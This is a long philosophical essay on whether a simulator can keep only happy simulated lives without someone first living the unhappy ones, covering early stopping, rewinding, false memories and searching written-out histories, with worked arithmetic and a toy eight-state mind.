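# Selecting simulated minds by how their lives turn out

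## The question, and why selection may come too late

Outcome selection means letting a simulated mind exist, or go on existing, only if its life meets a stated standard. Nobody can do this yet. A simulator (whoever decides which simulated minds or universes run, and for how long) might want to do it because a simulated mind could perhaps suffer as a person does, and nobody has to create one.

Suppose a simulator has 1,000 candidate lives and wants only the happy ones to exist. Each candidate is a complete starting state: a newborn's brain, a family, a town, and the rules by which they all change. The starting states aren't labeled happy or unhappy, so the simulator computes all 1,000 lives to the end, finds that 600 went well and 400 went badly, keeps the 600 and deletes the rest. There is a short argument that the 400 deleted lives still happened.

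1. To select lives by how they go, the simulator must know how each one goes.
2. For a mind as rich as a human one, only computing the life yields that knowledge.
3. Computing a life is enough for someone to live it.

So by the time the simulator rejects a life, someone has already lived it. Deleting the file removes the record of the 400 bad lives but not the pain in them, and running the 600 good lives again as the "real" ones adds at most some happiness. Running trial lives, meaning lives computed to find out how they go, therefore creates the bad lives it was supposed to screen out.

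The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks selection can work has to deny a step. Step 2 is less obvious than it looks. In a deterministic simulation, the starting state and the rules already settle everything that will happen, so in that sense the answer exists from the beginning, but it is difficult to extract. A commenter on *The Cacophony Hypothesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong which denies that simulation creates new minds, illustrates this with a pebble. Under a suitable code, the pebble's state could stand for the answer to which ice cream Alice likes best, but to write down that code, one must already have simulated Alice somewhere else. On the other hand, the simulator needs only one bit, a pass or a fail, and computing the life also produces every other detail of it. It is a strong claim that no smaller computation could produce that bit alone, and it depends on computational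 irreducibility, the property of a process whose result nobody can reach by a method much shorter than going through its steps.

Fertility clinics already select among possible people without running into this problem. A clinic takes a few cells from each embryo, reads the DNA and estimates, for example, the risk of an inherited disease. People object to embryo selection for other reasons, but the genes provide evidence about a life before anyone has lived it. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Can you have an egoistic preference about your own birth?* puts the threshold for harm at consciousness, so a fetus aborted before it becomes conscious suffers no harm, and nothing will ever matter to a mind that nobody runs.

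The clinic's way of avoiding blame leaves it with poor information. Genes can reveal a disease, but not a bereavement at forty or a bad marriage. A simulator who inspected only starting states would likewise give up knowing how the lives go.

### What counts as turning out well

The simulator also needs a standard, and "happy" is too vague. It could mean that the good in a life outweighs the bad by enough (a good total), that the life never contains anything terrible, or that it ends well. A life can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, we could score each of four stages of a life from −10 to 10, and count a total of 10 or more as good, a stage of −5 or lower as terrible, and a last stage of 5 or more as a good ending.

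| Life | Childhood | Youth | Middle age | Old age | Total | Standard it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 9 | 9 | −9 | 3 | 12 | Good total only |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 | No terrible moment only |
| Clara | −6 | −1 | 3 | 9 | 5 | Good ending only |

Each standard keeps exactly one of the three lives, and a different one each time.

Each has something in its favor. The total lets good years make up for bad ones, which is how most people think about ordinary disappointments, though they are less sure that good years can make up for torture. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering starts from the idea that no amount of happiness cancels out extreme torture. It defends interpreting this to mean that the two are incomparable and that preventing the suffering takes moral priority. Someone who accepts that will reject Anna, however good her youth was. The case for endings is that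 many people would prefer a life that improves to one with the same total that gets worse.

The choice of standard affects how bad the timing problem is. If the standard is a good ending, a life computed stage by stage has to run to its last stage before the simulator can judge it, so Clara's childhood happens whether she passes or not. A rule against terrible moments lets the simulator reject a life as soon as one occurs, but by then the moment the rule was meant to prevent has already happened.

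### Why computing a life might be living it

Step 3 depends on substrate independence, the thesis that the right computation gives rise to a mind whatever material carries it out. The idea comes from functionalism, the view that a state is a pain because of its role, which consists of what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theories of consciousness, compares this to a heart, which is a heart because it pumps blood, whether it is made of muscle or titanium. Computational functionalism is the narrower view that these roles are roles in information processing.

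The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the thesis famous outside the philosophy of mind with *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003). He argues that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably die out before reaching technological maturity, mature civilizations run hardly any simulations of their ancestors, or we almost certainly live in such a simulation. The argument depends on simulated people having experiences, because we have experiences and otherwise could not be simulated people.

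Bostrom assumes only a weak form of substrate independence, that copying the computational processes of a human brain in fine enough detail would suffice for experience. His example of fine enough detail was the individual neuron in the 2001 draft and the individual synapse in the published text. He does not claim that anything coarser would fail. If he is right, someone lives every life that the simulator with 1,000 candidates computes synapse by synapse. His assumption doesn't settle whether anyone lives a rougher trial. If a trial could be rough enough that nobody lives it, yet accurate enough to give the verdict, the simulator could test the candidates without anyone living the trial lives.

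Bostrom called his weak form "quite widely accepted". Opinion has shifted somewhat since. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, describe computational functionalism as mainstream but certainly not the consensus. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) goes further and says that AI systems that reproduce human abilities, apparently without being conscious, have shaken its foundations. That seems a weak reason to doubt Bostrom's version. A language model does not copy the structure of anyone's brain, so even if it lacks experience, that is little evidence about a machine built to copy that structure.

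*Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (Elamrani, 2025) describes an older and more relevant thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, in which a hundred billion people each play the part of one neuron, signal to each other by radio, and together reproduce the functional organisation of a human brain. Block thinks it implausible that the crowd has experiences of its own. Anyone who agrees with him has reason to hesitate over step 3, because the crowd copies the brain in the way Bostrom requires. But they would then have to explain what the neurons contribute beyond their organisation.

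Chandaria and colleagues break the computational view into separate claims: the brain's relevant dynamics must be computable in principle, a machine that could actually be built must be able to compute them, and the simulation must preserve whatever organisation mental states depend on. If either of the first two fails, the simulator cannot compute a human life faithfully, so the selection trial never takes place. If only the last fails, the simulator gets a complete and accurate life history, but nobody has lived that life.

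A lived life involves harm only if the one living it is a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. Butlin and Lappas contrast such a being with a wheelchair, which can matter a great deal, but only because of the person who uses it. They think sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, is plausibly enough to make a being a moral patient, because suffering is against the interests of whoever suffers and people owe it to such beings to reduce it where they can. Even an enormous simulation may contain no moral patients. In the chapter *Do simulated lives matter?*, the philosopher David Chalmers finds few ethical issues in simulating a universe without life, as cosmologists already do. But if step 3 is true, the simulator's 1,000 candidates do raise ethical issues, and computing the bad ones would be mind crime, which is harm done to conscious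 beings that exist only inside another system's computations.

### If no digital computer is conscious

Some theories of consciousness reject step 3. Biological naturalists hold that consciousness needs the right kind of biological system. John Searle, who named the view, compared consciousness to digestion, which a computer can simulate without digesting any food. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. In Seth's account, the brain constantly predicts the body's internal state to keep the body alive, and we experience those predictions as feelings. A simulated body has numbers that represent blood sugar, but nothing in the computer will die if they fall too low. Block now defends the more cautious "meat hypothesis", which says that certain biological mechanisms may be necessary for consciousness.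 In humans, these mechanisms and certain functional roles both occur together with consciousness, and nobody knows which of the two it depends on.

The usual reply is that some processes are still real when simulated. A simulated hurricane makes nobody wet, but a simulated calculator really adds 2 and 2. Chandaria and colleagues, who use both examples, conclude that Searle's comparison assumes an answer to whether minds are more like hurricanes or calculators. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) concedes that neither a static description nor a film of a brain is conscious, but denies that this settles anything about a machine with the right internal causes and effects. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth appeals to may not be unique to living things.

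Integrated information theory leads to a similar denial without appealing to life. It ties consciousness to how much a physical system as a whole constrains its own past and future states, beyond what its parts do separately. This quantity, written Φ, depends on the causal structure of the hardware, whatever program it runs. Chandaria and colleagues cite an example from Findlay and others in which a network of four binary units has a Φ of 391.25, while a 117-unit computer built to reproduce the network's output exactly has a Φ below 6. An ordinary processor, which fetches and executes instructions one after another, is unlikely to have a high Φ even when it simulates a brain. The example is less decisive against computational functionalism than the gap in Φ makes it seem. The computer uses a different algorithm to produce the same outputs, so a computational functionalist could agree that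 the network and the computer differ in consciousness.

Suppose that one of these theories is right and that the simulator uses ordinary chips. Then nobody lived the 400 bad lives or the 600 good ones, and selection neither harms nor benefits anyone. This possibility weakens the reason to worry about trial lives, but it equally weakens the reason to keep the good ones. If there is a one-in-ten chance that simulated people feel anything, the expected suffering in the trials and the expected happiness in the kept lives both shrink to a tenth, so the ratio between them stays the same.

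That reasoning assumes that only conscious beings can be moral patients. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists philosophers who disagree and base moral standing on kinds of desire or agency that may not require consciousness. On their view, a simulated person who feels nothing might still have projects, and the simulator might wrong that person by ending those projects.

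Integrated information theory permits conscious machines if their hardware has the right physical feedback, and according to the blog post *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, Seth is open to consciousness in artificial systems that are "in some relevant sense alive". So a simulator could make selection work by running all the trials on ordinary chips, where nobody would live them, and then rerunning the good lives on a substrate where somebody would. The second run would have to follow the first very closely, which is much easier to arrange for a network of four units than for anything like a nervous system. The simulator would also have to be right about consciousness, because if computational functionalism is true, the trials contain 400 people living bad lives.

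### Ways round the argument

Most ways of selecting simulated minds don't rely on these theories, but try to weaken or avoid another step. A simulator who starts every life and stops or rewinds the ones that turn bad relaxes step 1 by judging each life on only part of it. A simulator who searches through written-out life histories hopes to avoid step 3, since reading a record doesn't compute a life, though the record must first be produced somehow.

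Shortcuts are aimed at step 2. In Anthony Aguirre's story *A Simulacrum of Revenge*, a djinn who wants a simulated human to suffer learns to calculate the human's state at any later time without the steps between, and begins to worry that the human will miss most of the suffering. A kinder simulator would want the human to miss it. The forum post *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* suggests a cruder version, in which the simulator skips the computations that involve suffering and guesses their results, but the simulator would need some way to recognise those computations before doing them.

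A simulator who reverses a computation after running it, or holds many lives in a quantum superposition, still accepts step 2. They compute everything and hope that step 3 doesn't apply to this kind of computation. Forecasting is again an attempt to avoid step 2, by using a model too simple for anyone to live in. It usually relaxes step 1 too, because a forecast gives the simulator only the odds of how a life will go.

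## Running every life and stopping, rewinding or editing the bad ones

The simplest procedure is to run every life to the end and then delete the ones that went badly. Suppose the simulator's next 1,000 candidates are a worse batch than the first, with 200 good lives worth +50 each and 800 bad lives worth −30 each, where zero is a life no better or worse for the person than never existing. After the deletions, the archive contains only the 200 good lives, worth +10,000 in total. But people lived through all 1,000 lives, which total 200 × 50 − 800 × 30 = −14,000, whereas running none of them would have totaled zero.

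The same values give +18,000 for the earlier batch of 600 good lives and 400 bad ones, but only because that batch was already good overall.

### Stopping early

A simulator who watches the lives can do better. Suppose the bad lives are bad at a steady rate and the simulator stops each one a quarter of the way through. Each bad life then counts for −7.5 instead of −30, and the total is 10,000 − 6,000 = +4,000.

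That assumes the simulator never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that 20 of the 200 good lives start out as miserably as the bad ones, at −7.5 for the first quarter, but would recover later. The simulator stops those too. The remaining 180 good lives contribute 9,000, the 820 stopped lives contribute −6,150, and the total falls to +2,850.

More generally, let N be the number of lives, p the share of them that are good, G the value of a good life, −B the value of a bad one, and s the fraction of a bad life that passes before the simulator stops it. Without mistakes,

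total = N × [p × G − (1 − p) × s × B]

This is positive when s is smaller than pG / ((1 − p)B). In the example the limit is 10/24, so the simulator has to stop the bad lives before they are about 42% complete. If only 5% of the lives were good, the limit would be about 9%. A simulator who never stops anyone early (s = 1) needs at least 37.5% good lives to break even.

Wrongly stopping a good life costs 57.5, because the simulator loses the +50 and gets −7.5 instead. Letting a bad life run to the end costs an extra 22.5. So 70 wrongly stopped good lives, or 178 overlooked bad ones, would wipe out the whole +4,000. The simulator can reduce the suffering by stopping sooner, but will then have less to go on. For example, at a tenth of the way through, the bad lives cost only −3 each, but if 100 of the good lives still look bad at that point, the total is lower than with the later and more accurate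 check:

| Procedure | From the good lives | From the bad lives | Total lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run everyone to the end | 10,000 | −24,000 | −14,000 |
| Stop at a quarter, no mistakes | 10,000 | −6,000 | +4,000 |
| Stop at a quarter, 20 good lives stopped too | 8,850 | −6,000 | +2,850 |
| Stop at a tenth, 100 good lives stopped too | 4,700 | −2,400 | +2,300 |

The benefit of intervening depends on bad stretches lasting. Suppose a simulator runs 1,000 lives, each with four quarters worth +10 or −10, and each quarter has a 60% chance of being +10. If fortune persists, the last three quarters always match the first. Left alone, 600 lives end at +40 and 400 at −40, for a total of +8,000. Stopping the 400 bad lives after one quarter raises the total to +20,000.

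If each quarter of a life is drawn independently, the simulator can't use the first quarter to predict the rest. In that world, 1,000 lives also total +8,000 on average, but stopping the 400 that start badly lowers this to +5,600, because each of them had an average of +6 still to come. If the draws were mostly bad, the simulator would have a reason to stop people, but that reason would apply equally to people with happy childhoods, and it would have been better not to start any of the lives.

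But in a mixed population where the simulator can't tell the two kinds of life apart, stopping the lives that start badly breaks even when only one life in six is of the persistent kind, and helps when more are. Human lives presumably contain both lasting and temporary suffering, since chronic pain tends to last, while most people recover from a broken leg.

The sums also treat the happiness of 200 people as making up for the misery of 800 others. Someone who thinks that nothing outweighs torture will reject this if the bad quarters include torture. The sums give no weight to the stopping itself, although a person whose life the simulator halts halfway might call it killing. Their standard is the total, so they don't help a simulator who cares about good endings.

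### Rewinding

When a life turns bad, the simulator could restore a copy saved before the trouble started and try again, instead of ending the life. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, describes such a program in *Causal Universes* (2012) to show that time travel which changes the past is easy to compute. The program saves the state of a simulated universe every nanosecond. When somebody in it uses a "Time-Changer" at 9pm, the program loads the copy from 8pm, inserts the device and its user, and continues from there. It stops computing the old 9pm world, which Yudkowsky regards as equivalent to killing everyone in it, and he is amazed that writers of time-travel stories so rarely notice this.

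The program has to insert something, because a deterministic simulation restarted from the same state will do the same thing again. A simulator who rewinds to avoid suffering must likewise change something and hope that the new version goes better. If one attempt in five at a given year goes well, the simulator will on average compute four bad versions of that year for every good one, the same ratio as 800 bad lives to 200 good ones. The person at least survives, with the earlier years intact, and the final record shows one uninterrupted happy life.

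Rewinding can prevent a pain only if it happens before the pain starts. Someone who slams a door on a finger takes a noticeable fraction of a second to feel it. A simulator who saved the program's state every nanosecond would have ample time to detect the injury and load an earlier state before the signal reached the brain, so nobody would feel the pain. Grief is harder to detect in time. In the 2001 draft of his simulation paper, Bostrom mentions skipping back a few seconds and rerunning the simulation, but as a way to stop simulated people from noticing glitches.

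If the rewind comes too late, the hour from 8pm to 9pm now contains no suffering on the simulation's clock, but on the clock of the computer running it, a bad hour came first and a better one followed. A commenter on *Causal Universes* objects that the ordinary passage of time also removes the world of an hour ago, unless past people still exist in some timeless sense. That seems right, but it doesn't help the simulator, because the discarded hour exists or is gone in the same sense as any other past hour. Even if it is gone, its suffering still happened, just as the pain of last year's toothache did.

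Rewinding can also happen when nobody intends to select anything. In *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?*, the computer scientist John Regehr discusses Time Warp, a technique for speeding up simulations that run on many processors at once. Normally the processors have to keep in step, since something that happens in one region may affect the next, and the waiting slows the simulation. Time Warp lets each processor run ahead. If a processor then receives a message about something that should have affected it earlier, it restores its state from that time and recomputes from there, taking the message into account.

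Suppose one processor simulates a town and has reached Friday when it receives a message that a truck should have arrived on Tuesday. It goes back to Tuesday and adds the truck. A woman in the town who broke her leg on Wednesday now breaks it again, unless the truck changes her plans. Regehr points out that a simulated person might be dead for a while before a rollback brings them back, and might not die the second time. In principle, a late message could undo years of simulated time.

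Programmers can prove that Time Warp always gives the same final answer as the slow method. The proof covers whether the woman's leg is broken at the end, but not how many times she was in pain along the way. Regehr asks whether these speculative experiences count and, if they don't, why not. One possibility he lists is that rollbacks are too small to matter to a simulation big enough to contain minds, much as quantum effects are too small to matter to us. This might be true of rollbacks of a microsecond, but it is hard to believe of a rollback from Friday to Tuesday. He prefers the more radical answer that every world mathematics can describe already exists, and that simulating one makes no difference to anybody in it.

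Another argument for Time Warp doesn't help a simulator who rewinds to remove a pain. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) suggests that a mind may be located wherever its computation takes place, as the number 12 is located wherever there are twelve objects. If so, two identical computations of a broken leg might be one pain in two places, and the repetition would add nothing. But the simulator computed that pain only once, and the better version that replaced it is a different computation.

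### Pain that nobody remembers

Rewinding removes every memory of the bad stretch, and some people think this is enough. The blog Conscious Entities (2013) describes a friend of its author who considers a pain he has completely forgotten to be as good as one he never had. He admits that he would have minded at the time, but argues that his mind is now exactly as it would have been without the pain, so there is no difference to worry about. One could answer that in ordinary life forgotten pain leaves traces, such as a fear of dentists, but this doesn't apply to a rollback, because the restored mind matches the saved copy bit for bit.

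The friend might say, "I don't need to mind now," and he may be right about the restored person. But it doesn't follow that nothing bad happened, and he has already admitted that somebody minded. His argument also depends on comparing the earlier mind with a later one, and the 800 people whose lives the simulator deletes have no later minds. To cover them, he would have to claim that pain stops mattering when the person who felt it is gone. Conscious Entities mentions military interrogators who supposedly reason this way, holding that torture is acceptable if they plan to kill the prisoner anyway. Since everyone dies, the same reasoning would excuse torturing anyone.

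People's reactions to real and imagined amnesia are more mixed. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in *The Intimate Contest for Self-command*, recalls that when his wife gave birth after two hours on sodium pentothal, someone told him that the drug doesn't reduce the pain but only stops you from remembering it. He found it strange that the prospect of pain couldn't scare him once he had seen that he wouldn't remember it. On AskPhilosophers, where philosophers answer questions from the public, one of them describes an offer of $10,000 for an hour of torture, followed by a drug that makes you forget it. If forgotten pain didn't matter, this would be free money, yet many people would hesitate. They might also doubt that the drug will work, but that can't fully explain their hesitation if they would want more money for three weeks of torture than for an hour.

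The best-known case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit and is retold by Savulescu in *Why philosophy is important to medical ethics*. You need an operation that will be excruciating for several hours, with no anesthetic, after which a drug will make you forget it. You wake up in bed, and the doctors don't know whether you are the patient who had the operation yesterday or the one who must have it today. Parfit thinks you have reason to hope it was yesterday. In the version paraphrased in *Parfit on Pains, Pleasures, and the Time of Their Occurrence*, yesterday's operation was the longest of its kind ever performed, and most people would still hope to be the patient who had it.

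Parfit (1995) calls this a bias towards the future, in which we care more about good and bad experiences when they still lie ahead. It need not mean that pain no longer matters once it is over and forgotten. The patient is relieved that the pain is over, and it can only be over if it happened. The simulator is also in a different position from the patient, because before the run all the pain lies ahead. A surgeon who could choose in advance between a long agony and a short one, both followed by amnesia, should obviously choose the short one.

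Doctors' behavior supports the same conclusion, although it is weaker evidence than it looks. Salis and Brenna (2022), in *Ethics of Amnestics and Analgesics*, ask why a patient who won't remember the pain should also get painkillers. Doctors do tolerate some pain that patients will forget. When a doctor resets a broken bone under conscious sedation, the patient may wince or cry out and be unable to recall it shortly afterwards. But Salis and Brenna know of no setting where doctors give a drug for amnesia and nothing for the pain.

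Part of the reason is physical. Untreated pain during surgery can slow healing and lead to chronic pain, and existing drugs may leave unconscious memories behind. These reasons wouldn't apply to a simulator, because a rollback would undo all of those effects. But Salis and Brenna's distinction between pain as a sensation, which painkillers treat, and the later burden of the memory, which amnesia treats, would still apply. A rollback would erase the memory completely, but the simulated mind would still have felt the pain.

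Even if pain requires memory, the woman with the broken leg meets that requirement, because her memory works normally until the rollback. From Wednesday to Friday she remembers the fall, dreads moving and knows how long it has hurt. Parfit took sleeping pills that had a similar effect to a rollback, which he describes in a passage under the heading *amnesia* on Pablo Stafforini's website. After taking one he could stay awake for an hour and later remember nothing of the second half. During that half-hour he was awake and could think about his situation. He was continuous with his past self but not with the man who would wake up in his bed, so he was on what he calls a psychological branch-line, which would soon end. The woman is on a branch-line too until the rollback.

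### Editing out the pain

A more promising idea is to never compute the pain. Bostrom mentions that simulators could skip parts of people's mental lives and give them false memories of what they would typically have experienced in the gap. He notes that this would allow a "farfetched" solution to the problem of evil, in which there is no suffering in the world and all memories of suffering are illusions. He adds that nobody can take this seriously while suffering.

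Editing creates the opposite problem to rewinding, because nobody feels the original pain but somebody has to live with the memory of it. *Conscious Entities* asks whether a false memory of pain should concern us. It surely should if it causes nightmares, because the nightmares are real. The simulator could write in milder memories, but the person would then behave differently, and the life would diverge from the one the simulator meant to run.

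The simulator also has to produce the false memories. It could use a standard memory for an hour in a dentist's chair, because one such hour is much like another. But a prisoner's memories of a year in prison would depend on what he thought and did there, and if the simulator can only find that out by computing the year, somebody has lived through it. Other people, such as his cellmate, also need to interact with him, so something has to move and speak in his place while his own experiences are missing.

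To get round this, Turchin and colleagues suggest that a benevolent AI could simulate the human past if it turned off people's experiences during periods of intense pain. Above a certain threshold of pain, the person would become a philosophical zombie, a being that behaves like a conscious person but experiences nothing. Afterwards the person could have bleak, false memories of the episode, and nobody around them would have noticed any difference.

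This could make a large difference to the 1,000 lives. Suppose that 20 of the 30 points lost in each bad life come from intense pain. Switching off those episodes would raise the value of each bad life to −10 and the total to 10,000 − 8,000 = +2,000, without stopping or rewinding anybody. It would not improve bad lives that consist mainly of loneliness or boredom and never reach the threshold.

It is doubtful whether such a switch could exist. If computational functionalism is true, pain is a kind of information processing, and the same processing produces the scream, the plea for help and the later memory, so the simulator couldn't remove the pain without changing that processing. Turchin and colleagues set aside whether zombies are possible, and acknowledge that consciousness may be a general side effect of computation. In *Why Make a Matrix?*, Bostrom (2005) says that there is no consensus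 that zombies are possible even in principle, and that some people think anyone who acts sufficiently like a normal human must be conscious.

The simulator could keep a person's behavior the same but change the processing that produces it. This would be easiest during an hour of agony, when a person may do little more than scream and thrash about. A fairly crude program could imitate that, much as an actor can. Imitation is harder when the person in pain has to comfort a child, argue with a doctor or decide whether to agree to an amputation, because doing it accurately may require a program that contains much of the person's mind. A severely depressed person may keep going to work for years, and the program would have to imitate all of that too.

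If consciousness depends on the hardware, as integrated information theory holds, a switch that really turns experience off looks more feasible. The simulator could run the program on a machine that supports experience and move it to ordinary chips whenever the pain gets too bad. Both machines would do the same processing, so the person would behave the same way on either. They would go from agony to no experience and back without ever thinking or saying that anything had changed. Some people will conclude from this that experience is stranger than they thought, and others will reject the theory.

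The simulator also couldn't check that the switch had worked by asking the simulated people, who would insist that it hurt either way. In the example, the total is +2,000 if the switch works and −14,000 if it doesn't, so the expected total is positive only if the simulator is more than 87.5% sure that the switch works. *Conscious Entities* imagines a patient in the same position as the simulated people. A doctor with a machine for measuring consciousness tells him that he is a zombie who has never felt real pain, so he won't need an injection before they strap him down.

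## Searching through written-out life histories instead of running them

Every procedure so far runs the lives, at least for a while. A simulator could instead write out every conceivable history of a life and cross out the ones that break the laws of nature or contain too much pain. Each remaining history describes a good life, and the simulator seems never to have run a bad one.

The idea comes from another part of *Causal Universes*, where Yudkowsky uses it for a kind of time travel that rewinding can't produce. In the Harry Potter books, a Time-Turner takes its user back an hour without changing history. Someone who goes back from 9pm to 8pm was already part of what happened at 8pm. A program can't compute such a world in chronological order, because who arrives at 8pm depends on what happens by 9pm, which in turn depends on who arrived at 8pm.

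Yudkowsky's solution uses the Game of Life, the mathematician John Conway's grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every tick, a cell with three live neighbors is alive, a cell with two stays as it was, and any other cell is dead. Yudkowsky takes a 4-by-4 grid and adds time travel by having one chosen cell, on the second tick, take its state from the third tick instead of from its neighbors on the first. Each tick takes 16 bits to record. If this universe lasts only three ticks, a complete history takes 48 bits, so there are 2^48 candidates, about 281 trillion. A computer can check them all and keep those that obey the rules. It may find more than one history with the same beginning, since the time-traveling cell can be consistently alive or consistently dead. A commenter adds that it could also find none.

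The grid and its history could be big enough to contain people. The computer lists every string of N bits, then marks each one 1 if it obeys the laws and 0 if it doesn't. Some of the strings marked 1 describe people who remember using Time-Turners. Yudkowsky wouldn't expect listing the strings to make anybody's experiences real, but he says he doesn't know whether marking them does.

Selecting lives by their outcome resembles using a Time-Turner, because whether a newborn exists depends on how their old age goes. But the laws inside the simulation still run forwards, so the simulator could compute these lives in the ordinary way. Searching through written-out histories is worthwhile only if it spares someone a burden that running the lives would impose.

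### A mind with eight states

Here is an invented mind that is small enough to check by hand. Its state has three bits, and it is in pain whenever the first bit is 1. It changes by this rule:

| State now | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state | 001 | 000 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 | 100 |

A mind that starts at 000 or 001 alternates between those two states forever and never feels pain. One that starts at 010 has two painless ticks and one that starts at 011 has one, and after that both are in pain forever. A mind that starts in any of the other four states is always in pain. Three bits are far too few for a real mind, so each state has to stand in for something like the full state of a brain.

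If a life lasts four ticks, its history takes 12 bits, and there are 4,096 candidate strings. The rule determines every state after the first, so only 8 of the strings are lawful, one for each starting state. Two of those 8 are painless: 000 001 000 001 and 001 000 001 000.

Suppose the computer checks the laws first. It applies the rule to the first state in a string, compares the result with the second state, and goes on to the next pair if they match. Most strings fail immediately. The 8 lawful strings pass every comparison, so by the time the computer looks for pain and rejects the 6 that contain it, it has already worked out every step of all 8 lives. This amounts to running every life to the end and deleting the bad ones, with a lot of extra work on strings that describe impossible lives.

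### Discarding the painful strings first

Looking for pain is easy in this example, because the computer only has to read the first bit of each state. If it checks for pain first, it can discard 3,840 strings without applying the rule to any of them. These include all 6 bad lives, and the remaining 256 strings contain no pain.

The computer still has to check those 256 strings against the laws, and some of them begin the same way as a bad life. One is 010 011 000 001. The computer applies the rule to 010 and gets 011, which matches. It then applies the rule to 011 and gets 100, which is pain. The string has 000 there instead, so the computer rejects it, but it had to compute the pain that would really have come next to find the mismatch.

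We can count how often this happens and compare it with running the lives:

| Procedure | Times the computer applies the rule | Times the result is a painful state |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 8 lives to the end | 24 | 17 |
| Run the lives that start without pain, stop each at its first pain | 9 | 2 |
| Search, checking the laws first | 4,672 | 2,992 |
| Search, discarding painful strings first | 312 | 80 |

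The second and fourth procedures apply the rule to the same four states, and neither goes past the first painful one. The better kind of search therefore resembles running each life and stopping at the first pain, except that it repeats the steps for every string that begins the same way. The search is 40 times worse than stopping early if computing the same pain again adds more pain, and equally bad otherwise.

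A smarter checker could compare one bit at a time, starting from the last, and stop at the first mismatch. It could then reject 011 followed by 001 without working out whether the mind is in pain. But it couldn't do this with 011 000 001 000, where a doomed mind breaks the rules by escaping into the happy loop. Every later step is lawful, and the first step is wrong only in its pain bit. Any checker that correctly rejects this string has to work out that pain comes next.

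The saving could be much larger for a brain. Suppose a painless brain state always differs from the painful state required by the laws in at least 1% of its neurons. A checker that tested neurons in random order would then find a mismatch after at most about 100 neurons on average, out of about 86 billion. No single check would compute anything close to the whole painful state, although the checks of different strings would together compute every part of it many times. This is an advantage over running the life if scattered fragments of a painful brain state don't add up to somebody in pain.

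The painless beginnings are another similarity to early stopping. When the computer checks 010 011 000 001, it goes through the first two ticks of a life it will never finish. The programmer Hal Finney (2005), in *Re: Time travel in multiple universes*, describes a human version from the film *Back to the Future*. Marty travels into the past, and his teenage mother falls in love with him instead of his father, so Marty will never be born. If only consistent histories can happen, something has to rule this one out, but the contradiction appears only after the romance has had its consequences. Finney points out that she had to live, breathe and fall in love for the paradox to be recognised, and he asks whether she was a zombie but has no answer.

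Discarding strings first also protects people much less if the simulator cares about endings. Suppose a life passes as long as its last tick is painless. Discarding the strings that end in pain leaves 2,048, and 4 of those begin 100 101 110. The computer checks the first two steps of that miserable life, which are lawful, and rejects the strings only at the last step, where a painless ending is impossible. The same happens with all 6 bad lives.

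A real simulator would also have trouble with the first test, because no single bit of a brain state indicates pain. Pain takes time, so the computer would have to detect it from a sequence of many ticks, and a string could contain almost enough of such a sequence and still pass as painless.

### Whether checking a life is living it

So far the comparison has treated checking a step as equivalent to running it, but they differ in one way. In a run, the computer produces each state from the one before, whereas in a search the states are already in the string. The computer reads 011, works out 100, compares it with the next state in the string, and discards it. Even when the string is lawful, the computer reads the next state from the string instead of using its own last result, so it never uses one result to work out another.

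If experience needs states that actually produce one another over many ticks, then nobody lives a life while the computer checks it. The simulator could find the two good lives by searching, in either order, and then run only those two. This assumption about experience is the main one that would have to be true for searching to be better than stopping early.

The post *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness* describes a hypothetical simulation of a human mind and its surroundings as a three-dimensional cellular automaton, and discusses whether playing back a complete recording of it differs meaningfully from computing it. Gidon, Aru and Larkum examined a similar question with a small simulation, in which they recorded the activity of each neuron in an artificial subject's "brain" while it responded to a visual stimulus, and then replayed the signals. A search is somewhere between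 a replay and a run, because the computer reads the states from a list, as in a replay, but applies the laws to them, as in a run. Someone who thinks a replay is conscious should therefore worry that a search is too, while someone who thinks a replay isn't conscious could still hold either view about a search.

*The conscious tape* argues that a purely computational analysis will never show that one way of producing a series of outputs creates consciousness and another doesn't. If that is right, people who think that consciousness is computation can't use the difference between checking and running to excuse the search. But they can reply that a computation includes how its later states depend on its earlier ones, as well as the states themselves. If the simulator changes the first state of a run from 010 to 000, everything afterwards changes, and the mind is happy. But if the simulator makes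 that change in a written string, the rest of the string stays the same and the computer rejects it. This difference looks principled, but that doesn't prove that experience depends on it.

Someone could also take the opposite view, that a written history is enough to make a life real. The physicist Max Tegmark comes close to this in *The Mathematical Universe* (2007). He argues that it is a mistake to equate time inside a simulated universe with the computer's steps. The universe can equally be regarded as an unchanging four-dimensional object, so the computer could store all of it, and the inhabitants should feel just as real as if the computer had calculated their lives moment by moment. If storing a life made it real, searching would be the worst method, because the list would contain every bad life before the computer had tested any of them. But Tegmark thinks it would be absurd for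 the existence of a memory stick to affect whether the universe it describes exists.

It is also hard to believe that the list by itself harms anyone, because each string is just a number. The life that starts at 010 is 010 011 100 101, or 1,253 in decimal, and the two good lives are 65 and 520. A shop's till stores a miserable life whenever it records a total of 1,253, and a computer that counts from 0 to 4,095 lists every life this mind could have.

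*The Tao of It and Bit* (2013) objects to Tegmark that the meaning of a string depends on the language that encodes it, and that with a suitable language the string "0" would specify every possible universe. In the case of the eight-state mind, if a first bit of 0 meant pain, the number 65 would describe a life of constant pain, and the digits don't determine which reading is right. A bare list also leaves out the causes and effects that functionalists care about.

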